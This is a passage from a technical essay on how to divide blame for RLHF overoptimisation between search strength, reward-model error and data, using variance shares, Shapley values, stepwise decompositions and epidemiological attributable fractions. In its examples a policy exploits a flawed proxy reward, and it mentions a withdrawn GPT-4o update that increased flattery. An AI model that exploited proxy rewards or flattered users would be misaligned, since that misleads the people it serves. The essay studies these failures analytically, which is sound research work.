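Correlation between factors can also be mistaken for interaction. Suppose developers avoid combining strong search with a poor reward model, so a survey of the noise example contains only three combinations, in equal numbers: N = 4 with s = 0.5, N = 4 with s = 1, and N = 100 with s = 0.5. The first-order index is 0.11 for search and 0.42 for error, which leaves 47% of the variance. If the factors were independent, that remainder would be interaction. Here it can't be evidence of interaction, because an additive formula fits any three such cells exactly. Measuring the interaction would require running the missing combination, N =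 100 with s = 1.

Statisticians have extended ANOVA to dependent inputs, but Owen and Prieur point out two problems. The extension requires every combination of individually possible values to occur, and not too rarely. This condition fails in the three-cell survey and even for correlated normal variables. The extension can also assign a factor negative importance, which would rank it below a factor that has no influence.

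### Shapley effects and their price

Owen and Prieur recommend the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a team produces among its members. Here the team is the set of factors, and the value of any subset is the variance it explains, Var(E[Y | the factors in the subset]). A factor's share is the increase in explained variance when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the factors could join. According to Owen and Prieur, Owen derived this measure for independent inputs in 2014. Song, Nelson and Staum recommended it for dependent ones in 2016 and named the resulting shares Shapley effects. (Applying the same rule to a single failure, instead of a variance, requires a baseline and raises different problems.)

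With two factors there are only two orders, and the share of the first factor is

½·[S₁ + (1 − S₂)],

the average of what it explains alone and what it adds to the other. Shapley effects are never negative, and they always add up to 100% of the variance. They also exist when some combinations are missing. In the example with correlated data quality and error, data gets 32% and error 68%. In the three-cell survey, search gets 35% and error 65%.

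If the factors are independent, Shapley effects divide each interaction term equally among the factors involved, so a factor's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices. In the three surveys of the noise example, the Shapley effect of search would be about 45%, 1% and 97%. Lewontin's objection therefore still applies, because Shapley effects also describe a particular population.

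Shapley effects also don't show where a share came from. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists among their limitations that they cannot distinguish interaction from dependence. Search's percentage includes half of a real interaction in the first survey and half of a leftover caused by missing runs in the three-cell survey, but the percentage doesn't show which. Reporting two numbers for each factor preserves more information, and *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) compares Shapley effects with a method that does this. In the example of data quality and error, the single figure of 32% doesn't show that data quality predicts the loss only through its association with error, but the pair 0.64 and 0 does.

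Another problem is that a factor can get a share without having any effect. Owen and Prieur show that if the outcome equals one normal variable, a second normal variable with no effect on the outcome still gets a share of ρ²/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two. The 32% comes from this formula. If two factors determine each other exactly, they always get equal shares. Reward-model error and the number of comparisons would be such a pair if every team used the same recipe and error depended only on the amount of data.

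Whether the 32% is reasonable depends on why data quality and error are correlated. If better data makes reward models more accurate, data quality is a real cause of the loss, and improving it would reduce the loss. But careful teams might buy better data and also train larger reward models, with only the size of the reward model reducing the error. Improving the data alone would then leave the loss unchanged. The correlation could be −0.8 in both cases, and the Shapley effects would be identical, because they depend only on how the values vary together in the population, not on what causes what.

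Shapley effects can also take a lot of computation, because their definition involves 2^d − 1 subsets of d factors. That is 7 subsets for three causes but more than a million for 20 separate settings. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) reduces the work to d + 1 evaluations of the outcome for each random draw. When the inputs are dependent, however, the method must draw values of some factors conditional on the values of others, so the analyst needs to know their joint distribution. For RLHF, each evaluation may also require training a policy.

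Developers who can run new experiments can deal with the correlation between data and reward model more simply, by treating the training recipe as the factor instead of the finished model's error and training every recipe on every dataset. The factors are then independent by design. The four reward models that Ivison and colleagues tested on RewardBench form such an experiment, with two model sizes, each trained on two datasets. Data accounts for 48.5% of the variance in their scores, size for 6.0% and the interaction for 45.5%.

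Size's share is only 6.0% because its effect reverses between the two datasets. Shapley effects would assign 71% to data and 29% to size, which doesn't show the reversal either.

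## Stepwise accounts that add up exactly but depend on the order

Shares of variance describe how runs in a population differ. For a single failure, we can always write its size as an exact sum of terms named after the causes, however strongly those causes interact. These terms seem to provide each cause's share of the blame.

### Three errors in learning theory

The best-known sum of this kind comes from the theory of machine learning. A learning algorithm looks for a function that will do well on new cases, but it has a limited class of functions to choose from and a limited sample of data. Its excess error is the amount by which it does worse than the best possible function. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) gives the usual three parts. Approximation error comes from restricting the search to the class, estimation error from fitting the sample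 instead of the whole population, and optimisation error from solving the fitting problem only approximately. With L for the error on the whole population,

L(output) − L(best possible) = [L(output) − L(best fit to sample)] + [L(best fit to sample) − L(best in class)] + [L(best in class) − L(best possible)].

The sum is exact because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. Any other intermediate values would also give an exact sum, so exactness is no evidence that the terms measure separate causes. A single change often affects several terms. A larger class of functions reduces approximation error but can increase estimation error, and more data reduces estimation error but means that reaching the same optimisation error takes more computation.

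Maier, Maier and David (2025) use this split in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, in an argument about Goodhart's law. They argue that all three errors are nonzero in practice, so a trained system never quite satisfies even a perfectly specified objective. Misspecifying the objective adds a further gap. Since nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will turn these gaps into serious failures, they call for limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI. Their argument requires only that a gap exists, so it does not depend on how the gap is divided into shares.

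They also state that none of the three terms can be negative, but this is wrong for optimisation error as they define it. Suppose an algorithm estimates a mean whose true value is 1 from a sample whose mean is 1.5, and L is the average squared error. The best fit to the sample is 1.5, with an excess error of 0.25. An algorithm that starts at 0 and stops early at 1.2 has an excess error of 0.04. Estimation error is then 0.25 and optimisation error is −0.21, because stopping early removed most of the error caused by the unrepresentative sample.

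*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) instead measures optimisation error on the sample, where it cannot be negative. The parts then add up only to an upper bound on the excess error, which includes the statistical error twice.

### The same split for proxy optimisation

Let J(π) be the average gold reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) its average proxy reward. Let π̂ be the policy that the developers obtained and π* the best one they could have had. Subtracting and adding Ĵ(π*) and Ĵ(π̂) gives

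J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the proxy underrates the best policy, the second is the optimiser's shortfall in proxy reward, and the third is the amount by which the proxy overrates the policy obtained. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a version with a KL penalty, and it holds for any proxy reward.

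The size of the overrating depends on which policy the optimiser chose, so "reward-model error" is an incomplete name for it. In the exploit example, suppose exploits get a proxy score of 10, and let π* be the policy that picks the best of 1,000 outputs by gold reward. The proxy scores that policy's outputs correctly, so the underrating is zero. The other terms are as follows.

| N | Optimiser's shortfall | Overrating | Total loss |
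|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.62 | 0.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | −4.27 | 9.48 | 5.21 |

The reward model is the same in every row, yet its apparent contribution grows from 0.15 to 9.48. Stronger search reduces the optimiser's shortfall but increases the overrating. Reducing N to 100 would have avoided most of the loss, yet reading the bottom row as shares of blame would imply that the optimiser had made the failure smaller.

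Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why the overrating is hard to control. In their simplest case, a learner chooses the action with the highest average reward in a dataset. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it is worst when an action with only a few recorded trials can have the highest average by luck. The same data produce both the error and the choice, and Jin and colleagues call the resulting term "spurious correlation". They also point out that the shortfall is never positive if the policy maximises the estimated reward. This account therefore attributes none of the harm to a perfect optimiser, however much its search causes.

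The terms can also change while the policy stays the same. In the noise example with N = 100 and s = 1, let π* be best-of-100 by gold reward. The underrating is 0, the shortfall is −1.04 and the overrating is 1.77, which add up to the loss of 0.73. Halving every score turns each one into the posterior mean and doesn't change which outputs best-of-N chooses, but the three terms become 1.25, −0.52 and 0. Adding a constant to every score also moves that amount between the underrating and the overrating, and preference comparisons cannot determine the constant.

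The identity is still useful for designing algorithms. Jin and colleagues subtract a margin from each estimate so that the result is unlikely to be too high. When the margins are large enough, the overrating is at most zero, and the total loss is at most twice the expected sum of the margins along the best policy's path. This guarantee doesn't depend on how much of the original overrating is attributed to the optimiser.

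A worst-case bound can have a reward-model term that does not depend on which policy the optimiser chooses, but the terms then no longer add up to the failure. Shi and colleagues bound the loss of two-stage RLHF by the reward model's largest error in estimating the reward gap between any two answers, plus a similar term for the policy. In the exploit example, that error is 15 at every N, although exploits lower gold reward by only 0.07 at N = 10.

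Even the terms of a bound may not separate the causes. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) assume that the true rewards are available and bound the policy's loss by three errors, one of which is optimisation error. Their limit on that error depends partly on how well the training prompts cover the relevant features, so it reflects the data as well as the optimiser.

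### Whichever change comes second

A more direct approach is to start from the baseline, introduce the causes one at a time, and credit each with the change in failure at its step. These changes also add up exactly. In the noise example, the baseline has N = 1 and s = 0, and the failing system has N = 100 and s = 1. Failure is again the loss against a perfect proxy with the same N.

Neither change alone adds any loss, and both together add 0.73, so whichever cause comes second gets the entire loss. In general, the second cause gets its separate effect plus the whole interaction contrast, so the two orders agree only if the contrast is zero. Three causes have six possible orders. (Averaging over the orders gives Shapley shares, which treat the causes symmetrically but still depend on the baseline.)

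The order can even change a contribution's sign. Going from a perfect reward model with N = 100 to the exploitable one with N = 1,000 lowers gold reward by 4.5. If search changes first, it adds 0.7 and the reward model subtracts 5.2. If the reward model changes first, it subtracts 0.7 and search subtracts 3.8, which is most of the loss.

The GSM8K scores that Ivison and colleagues reported for PPO also show the effect of order, although they may be mostly noise. The larger reward model raises the score by 5.0 points if it is introduced before the change of data and by 0.5 points if it is introduced after.

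Social scientists face the same choice when they compare groups. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) describes the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits the difference between two groups' average outcomes into two parts. For wages, one part reflects differences in characteristics such as education, and the other reflects differences in pay for people with the same characteristics.

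A reward model's mean error has this structure too, because the policy determines the mix of outputs and the reward model determines the error on each kind. In the earlier example with common and rare kinds of output, moving the policy and using the worse reward model together raised mean error by 0.536, of which 0.295 was interaction. A two-part stepwise account assigns that 0.295 to whichever change comes second, so the worse reward model accounts for 1% of the increase if it comes first and 56% if it comes second.

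Other decompositions report the interaction as a third part. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the general form, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) divides changes in exposure into reallocation, redesign and interaction. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, recommends the three-part version when the order of the changes is unknown. With only two parts, the pleasure of a cup of instant coffee would be attributed to either the water or the powder, whichever was added second.

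Naszodi's own data concern couples with the same level of education. In the three-part version, changing preferences reduced the share of such couples in Romania between 1977 and 1992. Adding the interaction to the effect of preferences makes that effect positive.

The three-part version depends on the starting point, though not on the order. In the noise example, starting from the baseline, both separate effects are zero and the interaction is 0.73. Starting from the failing system, undoing either change alone reduces the loss by 0.73.

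### Removing a cause

People often measure a cause's importance by how much of the failure would disappear without it. In the noise example, removing the noise and reducing N to 1 each eliminate 100% of the loss, so the two fractions add up to 200%.

Epidemiologists know this result well from the attributable fraction of an exposure, which is the share of cases that would not have occurred without it. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. If these differences are causal, 75% of the cases among people who do both are attributable to smoking and 67% to alcohol.

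Their explanation uses Rothman's model of sufficient and component causes. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together make the disease inevitable, and each condition in the set is a component cause. Removing any component prevents the cases that arise through that set. Each such case therefore counts once for every component, so the total across components has no upper limit.

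Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, illustrate the overlap with 35 cases of lung cancer among 1,000 people exposed to both asbestos and smoking. One case would have occurred without either exposure, 9 required only smoking, 4 required only asbestos and 21 required both. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases (86%) and removing asbestos would prevent 25 (71%, which the paper misprints as 61%). The percentages add up to more than 100% because each includes the 21 cases that required both exposures.

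In Rothman's terms, search and reward-model error are components of the same sufficient cause. Overoptimisation always requires some selection and some error in the proxy, so completely removing either one prevents all of it. The optimiser and the reward model can therefore each have caused 100% of the same failure, and these percentages don't help to rank the two.

Subtracting the other causes' shares from 100% also doesn't give the share of the remaining cause. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute in the 1970s over a claim that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that too little was left. Their objection assumed that each case had only one cause. Similarly, a developer who finds that a better reward model would remove 70% of a failure cannot conclude that better data would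 remove at most 30%.

The fractions are misleading even when they sum to less than 100%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* reports that the main known risk factors for breast cancer had an attributable fraction of about 25%, which people took to mean that 75% of the disease was not understood. That doesn't follow, because a factor can be part of the mechanism in a case that would have occurred without it, for instance through another mechanism.

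For oesophageal cancer, the published fractions for five risk factors add up to 115.8%. Under several assumptions, *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* instead assigns 41.9% of the deaths to the factors separately, about 33% to their interactions and 25.4% to other causes. The total is now 100% only because a third of the deaths are no longer assigned to any single factor.

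Removal fractions can also be too small. If two faults are each enough to cause a failure, fixing only one doesn't prevent it, so the fractions add up to zero. An average over different cases can hide both problems. In an example adapted from Pearce and Greenland, either strong search or a poor reward model is enough to cause failure on one prompt, while a second prompt fails only if both are present. Each cause alone makes half of the prompts fail and both together make all of them fail, so the interaction contrast is zero even though the causes are not additive on either prompt.

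### When the order is real

A stepwise account is legitimate when the changes happened in a known order and the developers measured failure after each one. Suppose a company switches to a noisier reward model in one release, while still using N = 1, and raises N to 100 in the next. The first release adds no loss and the second adds 0.73. This account is a correct history of the two releases because it follows the order in which the changes happened.

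Restoring the old reward model would remove the same 0.73 as reversing the second change, so the second change doesn't necessarily deserve all the blame, and the company doesn't have to reverse it. Rothman and Greenland describe a similar habit of treating a light switch as the only cause of the light because flipping it is usually the last step, even though the wiring and the bulb are just as necessary.

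The order of the stages in a training pipeline doesn't show the order in which a company changed them. The baseline and failing systems both went through the same stages, and the company might have changed its optimiser a year before it changed its data.

When several changes arrive together, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, there is no historical order to follow. Developers can still build and test intermediate versions, but they have to choose which ones to build, and a different choice can give each change a different share of the total effect.

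## Shapley shares and their dependence on the baseline

When a system's history doesn't favour one order of changes over another, a natural compromise is to average each change's contribution over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, the rule for dividing a team's product that also gives Shapley effects. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and researchers now use it widely to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, treating a model's inputs as the team. Much of the debate about what the shares mean comes from that work, and most of it also applies to the causes of a failure.

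### Averaging over every order

Let v(S) be the failure that developers add, relative to the baseline, when they switch the causes in a set S to their settings in the failing system and leave the others alone. With n causes, the Shapley value of cause i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of causes in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the causes in S come before i. The second is the amount that i adds at that point. For three causes, the weights are 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two ways of coming second, and 1/3 when it comes last.

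With two causes, whichever is added second gets the whole interaction contrast, so averaging the two orders gives each cause its separate effect plus half of the contrast. In the made-up table of search strength and reward-model accuracy, the contrast was 7, so search gets 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 points, or 45%, and the reward model gets 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 points, or 55%. These shares equal the average effects in a factorial analysis.

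The shares also depend on the scale of measurement. Relabelling 12 as 5, which removed this table's interaction, cuts search's share from 45% to 33%.

### Why the interaction splits equally

The usual argument for the Shapley value is a uniqueness theorem. Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four axioms for every possible v:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two causes get equal shares if they always add the same amount to any set of the other causes.
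- **Dummy:** a cause that never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if v is the sum of two quantities, a cause's share of v is the sum of its shares of those quantities.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof. Consider a failure of size 1 that occurs only if two causes are both present. The causes are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes each share one half. Any v with two causes is the sum of two separate effects and a multiple of this pure interaction, so additivity determines its shares. The same argument gives each cause one third of a three-way contrast.

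An equal split between two causes means that v gives no reason to favour either one. It isn't evidence that they contributed equally. The symmetry rule behind the split is sensible for partners dividing a profit, because neither has a better claim to the money if neither could have earned anything alone, but causes have no claims to compare. The function v records only the size of the failure under each combination of causes. It doesn't record whether one cause was a careless choice and the other was unavoidable, or whether one would be much easier to change.

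Efficiency, the requirement that shares add up to the total, is also harder to justify for causes than for profits. A profit is a fixed sum, so money that goes to one partner can't go to another. But removing either of two causes may prevent the whole failure, so making their shares add up to 100% is only a reporting convention.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) criticises the additivity axiom. One game theory textbook calls this axiom "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Without it, the remaining axioms also allow other rules, including one that gives an equal share to every cause that has any effect. Additivity has a clear meaning when failure is an average over prompts, because a cause's share of the average failure is then the average of its shares for the individual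 prompts. It is less clear why additivity should determine how to divide an interaction on a single prompt.

Kumar and colleagues also show that Shapley shares can be uninformative when effects multiply. If a model multiplies d independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets 1/d of the prediction, even if one is far larger than the others. The same happens in the noise example when the baseline is N = 1 and s = 0. A system with N = 1,000 and s = 0.1 loses 0.02 of gold reward, and one with N = 2 and s = 3 loses 0.39, but search gets half of the loss in both cases.

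### One failure, four baselines

Other baselines give very different Shapley shares. The table breaks down one failure in the noise example, with N = 100 and s = 1, where best-of-N loses 0.734 of gold reward relative to a perfect proxy. The joint term is the interaction contrast.

| Baseline | Search alone | Error alone | Joint term | Search's share | Error's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1, s = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.734 | 50% | 50% |
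| N = 4, s = 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.193 | 0.277 | 47% | 53% |
| N = 50, s = 0 | 0 | 0.659 | 0.076 | 5% | 95% |
| N = 1, s = 0.9 | 0.644 | 0 | 0.091 | 94% | 6% |

The loss is the product of a search factor U and an error factor V. Search's Shapley value is therefore the increase in U multiplied by the average of the old and new values of V. With a baseline of N = 50, U has already reached 90% of its final value, so search has little left to add. With a baseline of s = 0.9, the same is true of V and the reward model. (The 47% and 53% are close to the shares on the logarithmic scale because U and V increase by similar factors, 2.44 and 2.77.)

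The baselines in the table other than N = 4 and s = 0.5 all have zero loss, so the total to explain is the same for each. They also aren't specially chosen extremes. With s = 0, varying the baseline N from 1 to 100 gives search any share from 50% down to almost nothing. With N = 1, varying the baseline s from 0 to 1 gives search any share from 50% up to almost everything. Knowing that the baseline has zero loss therefore doesn't narrow down search's share.

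Even with a fixed baseline, a Shapley share need not match the effect of any change that developers could make. Going from a perfect reward model with N = 100 to the exploitable one with N = 1,000 lowers gold reward by 4.48. Search's Shapley share of that loss is 1.52, or 34%. This is the average effect of increasing search, which raises gold reward by 0.73 with the perfect reward model and lowers it by 3.76 with the exploitable one. Reducing N to 100 in the failing system would recover 3.76. Kumar and colleagues object to using Shapley values as advice for the same reason, since the effect of changing one input is only one of the quantities in the average.

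### Three causes and eight combinations

With search, the reward-model recipe and preference data as three causes, the formula uses the value of v for eight combinations. If the baseline is "no search, no reward model and no data", half of these combinations have no clear meaning. Developers can't train a reward model without data, which rules out the reward model alone and the reward model with search. An optimiser needs scores to maximise, which rules out search alone and search with data. An analyst could fill the gaps by assumption, for example by letting an untrained reward model give random scores, but the shares would partly depend on that assumption.

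Using a perfect reward model as the baseline raises a similar difficulty. If the cause is the finished reward model, its scores stay perfect whatever the data, so poor data has no effect. If the cause is the recipe for building the reward model, combining the baseline with poor data requires a recipe that gives perfect scores despite that data, which may be impossible.

These problems disappear if every baseline setting is one that developers could use. Suppose the baseline is N = 4 with an error variance s² of 0.25, and a poor recipe and a halved dataset each double the error variance. The failing system again has N = 100 and s = 1. The eight combinations of baseline and failing settings have the losses below. The middle row covers both a poor recipe with good data and a good recipe with poor data.

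| Recipe and data | N = 4 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | 0.109 | 0.265 |
| One poor | 0.189 | 0.460 |
| Both poor | 0.301 | 0.734 |

The Shapley shares are 46% for search and 27% each for recipe and data. Search's share was 47% when reward-model error counted as one cause, so dividing that error into two causes makes little difference here.

Search's Shapley share can depend heavily on how the other causes are grouped and how they combine, even when the failing system's loss stays the same. Suppose the baseline has N = 1 and no reward-model error, and either a poor recipe or poor data is enough to raise s to 1. Search gets 50% if reward-model error counts as one cause. If recipe and data count as separate causes, search gets 67% and they get 17% each. With the same three causes, search gets 33% if the error appears only when both recipe and data are poor.

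Kumar and colleagues found this problem in models with duplicate inputs. Adding an exact copy of one input can change the shares of all the others, even though the predictions stay the same. They point out that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree just because one audit counted a sensitive feature and its perfect proxy separately.

Real experiments raise a further problem when some changes help and others hurt. In the eight PPO runs that Ivison and colleagues scored on GSM8K, making all three changes lowered the score by 1.0 point. To the nearest point, the Shapley values are +3 for the larger reward model, −4 for the data mixture and 0 for the new prompts. The mixture is thus responsible for about 400% of the fall. The amounts still add up correctly, but percentages are no longer a sensible way to report them. (The noise in these scores could account for most of the differences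 anyway.)

### Many Shapley values for one failure

The uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen v. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) describe several ways to choose v for the same prediction, and argue that the theorem loses its force because these choices give very different results. The examples so far have used what they call Baseline Shapley, in which an absent cause takes its value from one fixed baseline. Other versions average over a population of possible values, in one of two main ways.

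Suppose a company always pairs a large reward model with a weak KL penalty and a small one with a strong penalty, and uses each pairing in half of its runs. A run fails if the penalty is weak, regardless of the reward model. The average failure rate is 50%, so a failed run leaves 50 percentage points to explain.

The conditional version uses the failure rate someone would expect after learning some of the run's settings. Learning that the reward model was large reveals that the penalty was weak, so the expected failure rate rises to 100%. The reward model and the penalty are equally informative, so each gets 25 points. The interventional version sets one factor and draws the other at random from the whole population. Changing the reward model then has no effect on the expected failure rate, so the penalty gets all 50 points.

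Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example with this structure to argue for the interventional version. They reason that asking about an input's influence means asking what happens when someone sets it, and setting it breaks its usual association with the other inputs. This is surely right for someone who wants to know whether the reward model caused the failure, since the conditional version is for questions about prediction.

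Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because the interventional version relies on combinations that may never occur in the data. A model has to extrapolate to these, and its behaviour there may have little to do with the case being explained. The objection applies in full if an analyst uses a statistical model fitted to past runs to predict the missing ones. It is weaker for developers who can train the missing systems and measure the result, though some of those systems would be odd, such as a small reward model with the weaker KL penalty that Ivison and colleagues reserved for their larger reward models.

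The conditional version can also give absurd results on real records. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a record in which every input has a value found nowhere else in the data. Learning any one value then identifies the record, so the first input in each order gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every input an equal share. Likewise, if a failing training run had a learning rate, a penalty weight and a dataset size that each appeared in no other run, each would get a third of the blame, whatever its effect.

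Sundararajan and Najmi found related problems in a simple model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model did not use seven of its ten inputs, yet the conditional version gave those seven nonzero shares, whereas Baseline Shapley gave them zero. Grouping similar values together makes the conditional version less erratic, but the shares then depend on how similar values must be to be grouped.

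### Following the chain from data to reward model

The interventional version that Janzing and colleagues recommend treats the causes as separate controls. But preference data affects the failure through the reward model's error, so setting the data should also change the error. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this by defining v(S) as the average outcome when someone sets the causes in S and everything downstream responds as it would in reality.

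Suppose N is fixed and the loss equals the reward model's error. The failing system's error is 1.0 above average, and the mean error of systems with equally poor data is 0.6 above average. Shapley effects could not distinguish two explanations of why poor data and high error go together. Poor data may cause the error, or careless teams may tend to have both poor data and a poor recipe, with only the recipe affecting the error. The table gives the shares assigned to data and error under each explanation.

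| Version | Data causes error: data, error | Careless teams: data, error |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, as separate controls | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| Conditional | 30%, 70% | 30%, 70% |
| Causal, all orders | 30%, 70% | 0%, 100% |
| Causal, data always first | 60%, 40% | 0%, 100% |

Only the causal versions distinguish the two explanations. They give data a share when improving it would reduce the loss, and none otherwise. Heskes and colleagues can also divide each share into direct and indirect effects. Data's share here is entirely indirect, because data affects the loss only through the error.

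The difference between 30% and 60% arises because asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier proposal, average only over orders that put causes before their effects, so data gets full credit for the error it causes. Heskes and colleagues think the choice of version depends on context. People often trace a chain of events back to its root cause, which favours the asymmetric version, but they may also imagine the events in different orders.

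Giving up symmetry makes the shares depend on the order of the causes, as in stepwise accounts. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. Its average output is 1/2, so an output of 1 leaves 1/2 to explain, and the symmetric shares are 1/4 each. If the analyst adds a causal link of zero strength from one input to the other, nothing about the inputs or outputs changes, yet the asymmetric shares become 0 and 1/2. In the noise example with a baseline of N = 1 and s = 0, putting the reward model first because training comes before search would raise search's share from 50% to 100%.

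*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related definition. In its example, education affects an employee's seniority, and both affect salary. Setting someone's education should change their expected seniority but not their age. The separate-controls version misses the change in seniority, and the conditional version wrongly changes the age as well.

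The number of interventions to evaluate can double with each additional cause. Parafita and colleagues therefore fit one causal model and use it to simulate every intervention, instead of deriving a separate formula for each. Their method still requires a known causal graph and data from which the effects of the interventions can be recovered. A single pass through RLHF has a fairly clear graph. But the method assumes a graph without loops, so when the policy also generates data for the next reward model, the graph needs separate variables for each round.

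### When the question supplies the baseline

Sarpong and Commey defend the Shapley value against the charge that changing the baseline changes the answer. In their example, a model multiplies two inputs, each equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the shares are 1/2 and 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), they are 0 and 1, because only the second input differs from the baseline. Each answer is right for its own comparison. Sarpong and Commey conclude that baseline dependence is "the correct behaviour", and is a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the single right answer.

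This is a good defence of the calculation, but it means that "search caused 47% of the failure" is incomplete. A complete statement would be that search accounts for 47% of the difference between this system and one with N = 4 and s = 0.5, with the interaction split equally. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist therefore includes the baseline and the choice of v.

Some questions imply a baseline. People usually ask for an explanation when something unexpected happens, and Kumar and colleagues, drawing on social science research, note that people want to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative. When an update makes a product worse, that alternative is normally the last good release. The causes are then the changes in the update, and the company could build most of the eight or more combinations of them. If OpenAI had tested all the combinations for the GPT-4o update it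 withdrew, Shapley shares of the increase in flattery would have had a clear meaning.

Using the last good release as the baseline can still understate a cause. If that release already used N = 50 with a perfect reward model, and the update introduced N = 100 and s = 1, search gets 5% of the loss. This share correctly describes the difference between the releases, but it leaves out the search they had in common, and the update would have caused no loss with N = 1.

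An average over several baselines still depends on which baselines are chosen, just as shares of variance depend on the choice of population. Search's average share over the four baselines in the earlier table is 49%, but a different set of four would give a different average.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses a natural baseline of this kind to explain why predictive models do worse in a new setting. It compares a source environment, where developers trained the model, with a target environment, where they deployed it. The causes are the distributions that changed between the two, such as the ages of patients or the relationship between age and vital signs. For each combination of these changes, the method estimates the model's performance by reweighting cases from the source.

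Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at hospitals in the American Midwest, then tested it on hospitals in the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew that age would be one of the causes of any drop in performance. The model's Brier score, a measure of error, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the change in age. Adding data from older patients and retraining then reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the combined data from both regions, or on the 250 available cases from the South alone.

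The share was useful here because it pointed to something worth fixing. It did not equal the benefit of the fix, and there was no reason to expect it to, since retraining changed the model but not the hospital's patients. The researchers had also created part of the problem themselves, so the study is a better test of whether the method can find a known cause than of whether its percentages are accurate.

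Zhang and colleagues' simplest example has the same kind of interaction as proxy failure, because moving the inputs does harm only where the model is wrong, just as moving a policy does harm only where the reward model is wrong. In the example, a model predicts Y from X, and both the mean of X and the true slope can change. Suppose the model has the correct slope of 1 in the source, where X has mean 0 and variance 1. In the target, the mean of X rises to 2 and the true slope rises to 1.5. The change in X alone adds no error, the change in slope alone adds 0.25, and both together add 1.25. The Shapley shares are therefore 40% for X and 60% for the slope.

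The method would be difficult to apply to RLHF because it assumes that the causal graph is known, that the distributions can change independently, and that the source contains every kind of case found in the target. An optimised policy may write outputs that the starting policy almost never wrote, so a few cases would get very large weights. *ShapShift* (2026) reviews other approaches to explaining such changes, including one that looks for regions of the input space where the relationship between inputs and labels has changed most. Those regions may be more useful to reward-model developers than a single percentage, because developers could use them to decide which comparisons to collect next.

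### Reporting the joint term

An analyst can also leave the interaction undivided. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes interaction indices, which extend shares from single causes to groups of causes. With two causes, the index for the pair is the interaction contrast. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) uses the same method to calculate the part of a variance that comes from a pair of inputs.

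The two best-known indices give different values for the single causes. With a baseline of N = 4 and s = 0.5, the Shapley–Taylor index gives 0.156 for search, 0.193 for error and 0.277 for the pair, which add up to the total increase of 0.626. The Shapley interaction index also gives 0.277 for the pair, but it gives the single causes their ordinary Shapley values of 0.295 and 0.331, each of which already includes half of the joint term. Its three values add up to 0.903, so treating them as parts of the failure would count the interaction twice. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes as a critical caveat that this index's values do not add up to the total.

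With three or more causes, the indices can also give different values for the interactions. Suppose a system has three possible faults and fails if at least two of them are present. If the third fault is absent, the other two reinforce each other, with a contrast of +1. If the third is present, either of the others is enough to cause failure, and the contrast is −1. The Shapley interaction index, which *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) describes as a weighted average of such contrasts, is 0 for each pair. The Shapley–Taylor index, if limited to pairs, is 1/3 for each pair and 0 for each single fault.

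*Joint Shapley values* (2021) proposes another measure, the joint Shapley value, and applies it to the same three-member example. The new measure gives positive values to the single members and to the group of three, whereas both older indices give the group of three a negative value. The older indices measure whether the members reinforce or duplicate one another, while the joint Shapley value measures how much a group adds when it joins as a unit.

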